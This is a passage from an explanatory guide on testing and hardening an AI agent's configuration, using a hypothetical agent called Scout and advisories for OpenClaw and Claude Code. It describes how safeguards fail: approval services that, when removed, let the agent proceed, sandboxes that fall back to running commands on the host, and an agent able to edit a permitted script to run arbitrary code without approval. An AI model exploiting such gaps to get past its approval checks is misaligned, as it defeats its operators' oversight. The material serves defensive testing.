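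Scanners are even less reliable at finding problems that involve several files. An experimental rule in the same study looked for credentials that one component read and another could send over the network. It flagged six repositories, and all six were false alarms. The researchers also didn't measure how many real problems their scanner missed. A scanner like theirs wouldn't report Scout's sample goal or missing spending limit.

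### 5. Repeat the checks in production

The team prints the effective configuration again inside the container that runs Scout in production. The listening address has changed to 0.0.0.0 because the container's start script sets an environment variable that overrides the settings file. The developer's laptop doesn't have that variable. Nothing outside the container needs to send Scout commands, so the team deletes the variable.

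Some problems don't show up in Scout's output at all, because the proxy or the firewall causes them. The team has to test for these from a machine outside its own network:

- Scan the server for open ports. OpenClaw includes a command for this in its advice on Docker, whose published ports can get past a host's ordinary firewall rules. It also warns that IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses, needs its own set of rules.
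- Try to connect without a token, then with the sample token. Both attempts should fail.
- Send a request that pretends to come from a local address. A proxy normally records the sender's address in a header, a labelled line at the top of the request. If the proxy keeps a header that the sender wrote, a stranger can supply a false address. OpenClaw tells operators to make the proxy overwrite the header.

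These tests show what a stranger can reach on the day of the test, but they reveal little about how the agent will respond to instructions from someone it trusts.

### 6. Remove each setting and each safety service in turn

The team then removes one thing at a time and checks whether Scout stops. The team should use a test payment card and a copy of the data, because Scout will go ahead with the action if it fails a test.

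| Removed | What Scout should do | What the original Scout does |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Ask for one and wait | Starts the model with no task |
| `SCOUT_TOKEN` | Refuse to start | Uses "change-me" |
| Spending limit | Refuse to start | Spends without a limit |
| Approval service | Refuse the action and continue other work | Carries out the action |
| Whole settings file | Refuse to start | Starts with the values in its code |

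This kind of test would have found a flaw in OpenClaw's connection to Feishu, a workplace chat service. According to GitLab's *GHSA-xh72-v6v9-mwhc* (2026), OpenClaw treated a configuration with no encryption key as valid and also accepted some blank tokens. Together, these faults could let requests reach the agent's commands without a login. The connection would have worked normally with the key in place, so an ordinary test wouldn't have revealed the problem.

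The substitute for a missing part can also be hard to notice. Before a May 2026 test release, OpenClaw (2026) silently tried other models if the operator had asked for the Codex harness and it wasn't available. It now stops instead. Sandboxes need a similar test. When the sandbox is off, OpenClaw refuses to run commands if the operator explicitly told it to use a sandbox, but runs them on the gateway's machine if the setting is blank.

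The team should run these tests the way the agent will run in production. When a person starts Claude Code with a broken settings file, it shows an error and offers to help fix the file. In an unattended run, Anthropic says, it usually skips the broken file or values and continues, except when it can't read an organisation-managed settings file at all. A misplaced comma could therefore remove every restriction in a settings file. Running `claude doctor` afterwards shows what Claude Code ignored.

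Testing what happens when a credential is missing also requires restarting the agent. According to OpenClaw's *Secrets management*, the gateway won't start if it can't find a credential it needs, but if it fails to reload its credentials while running, it keeps the last working set. Removing a credential from a running gateway may therefore produce no error, even if the gateway would fail to start without it.

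Besides removing a service completely, a team should test what happens when the service answers late or sends a garbled answer. Barbaste and colleagues found that Codex treats both as refusals. The team should also misspell a few values to see whether the program reports them.

Testing one removal at a time misses problems that appear only when two items are missing. The five items in the table form ten pairs, which is manageable. Fifty settings would form 1,225, so a team would have to choose the pairs that matter most, such as a missing token and a missing firewall rule.

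After these checks, Scout's settings file looks like this:

```yaml
goal: "Every Monday, compare five competitors' prices and draft a report"
goal_owner: maria.lopez
goal_review: 2027-03-01
token: ${SCOUT_TOKEN:?}
listen: 127.0.0.1
spending_limit: 0
allow: ["python compare_prices.py"]
price_tool: "npx -y @example/price-search@2.4.1"
```

If `SCOUT_TOKEN` is missing, Scout now stops with an error. The narrower Python permission works only if Scout can't edit `compare_prices.py`. Otherwise, Scout could put any code in that file and run it without approval.

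### 7. Watch for drift

A configuration that passes these checks can become unsafe after an update, a repair or an edit by the agent. OpenClaw's *Running the security audit* recommends running its audit command after every configuration change and before opening the gateway to a network. The `--deep` option also tests the running gateway and scans plugin and skill code.

The most useful warnings for finding leftovers concern settings that look active but aren't. OpenClaw's *Security audit checks* includes these:

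- The operator has configured a Docker sandbox but left sandbox mode off, so the detailed settings do nothing.
- A list of forbidden commands for connected devices contains patterns. The list matches only exact command names such as `system.run`, so it doesn't block a dangerous instruction typed into that command.
- The list of permitted plugins names one that isn't installed. If somebody later installs a plugin with that name, it may already have permission.
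- The installed version of a plugin differs from the recorded one.

Operators can also hide warnings they have decided to accept. The audit then adds a notice that its output may be incomplete, which helps a new employee who would otherwise assume from a clean report that nothing was wrong.

A clean report has other limits. The deep scan reads at most 500 source files for each plugin or skill and skips very large files, though it reports when it stops early. The audit's check for placeholder tokens covers only blank values and the words "undefined" and "null", so it misses other placeholders. None of the listed checks examines the agent's goal, but a team could check it by comparing the full prompt with an approved copy every day.

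The file can also be correct while the running program uses an old value. GitLab's *GHSA-xmxx-7p24-h892* (2026) describes an OpenClaw flaw that could let the gateway keep accepting an old token after the operator replaced it, until somebody restarted the program. An operator who replaced a leaked token would have thought the leaked one no longer worked. After changing a credential, the team should therefore try to log in with the old one.

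### Changing a default for existing users

Scout's developers also want to protect people who already use it. Suppose they decide that a blank spending limit should mean zero instead of unlimited. If they change it for everybody at once, an agent that has been buying office supplies for a year with a blank limit will stop.

The team could number each set of defaults. The update would write `defaults: 1` into the settings of every existing installation, and new installations would use set 2. A file with no number would get the newest set, so someone who copied an old sample file into a new installation wouldn't bring back the unlimited default. Existing users would see a notice and have until a fixed date to switch. Without a deadline, most would probably stay on set 1, because people rarely change settings that work.

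Some defaults are too dangerous to keep for a few more months because they could let strangers take control of the agent. OpenClaw changed one such default without a waiting period. When the login setting was blank, its gateway began generating and saving a token. Operators could still run an open gateway on their own machine by setting the login mode to "none", so an open gateway was more likely to be deliberate.

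An automatic migration can treat blank and explicit values differently. When OpenClaw (2026) retired an old access policy for the chat service Matrix, its repair command kept any list of permitted people the operator had written. If the old configuration had no list, the command switched it to pairing codes. This tightens only what people left blank, but it also keeps a list that somebody wrote years ago and forgot.

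Notices take less work but depend on people reading them. OpenClaw's *Gateway* marked one change as "BREAKING" and told operators who had configured both a token and a password to choose one before upgrading, or the gateway might not start. A better notice would show each operator only the settings that will change for them. The updater could produce it by comparing the operator's effective configuration under the old and new versions.

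The migration itself can cause problems. OpenClaw has fixed update trial runs that changed files on the operator's machine, updates that removed access to configured plugins, and failed migration checks on Windows that it hadn't reported accurately. An unofficial help page, CoClaw's *Config migration writes ${ENV_VAR} secrets into openclaw.json (upgrade security risk)*, warns that an upgrade can replace a reference to an environment variable with the plain-text password. The page is weak evidence of how often this happens, but comparing the settings file before and after an upgrade would catch it.

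A team should try a new default on a copy of one installation first. Anthropic's *managed settings* tells administrators to confirm on one machine that a new policy has loaded before they send it to the rest. The team should also let the agent do a normal day's work on the copy, since a file can load correctly and still block something the business needs. If the team has to roll back, it should restore only the setting that caused the trouble, because restoring the whole file would bring back every old default.
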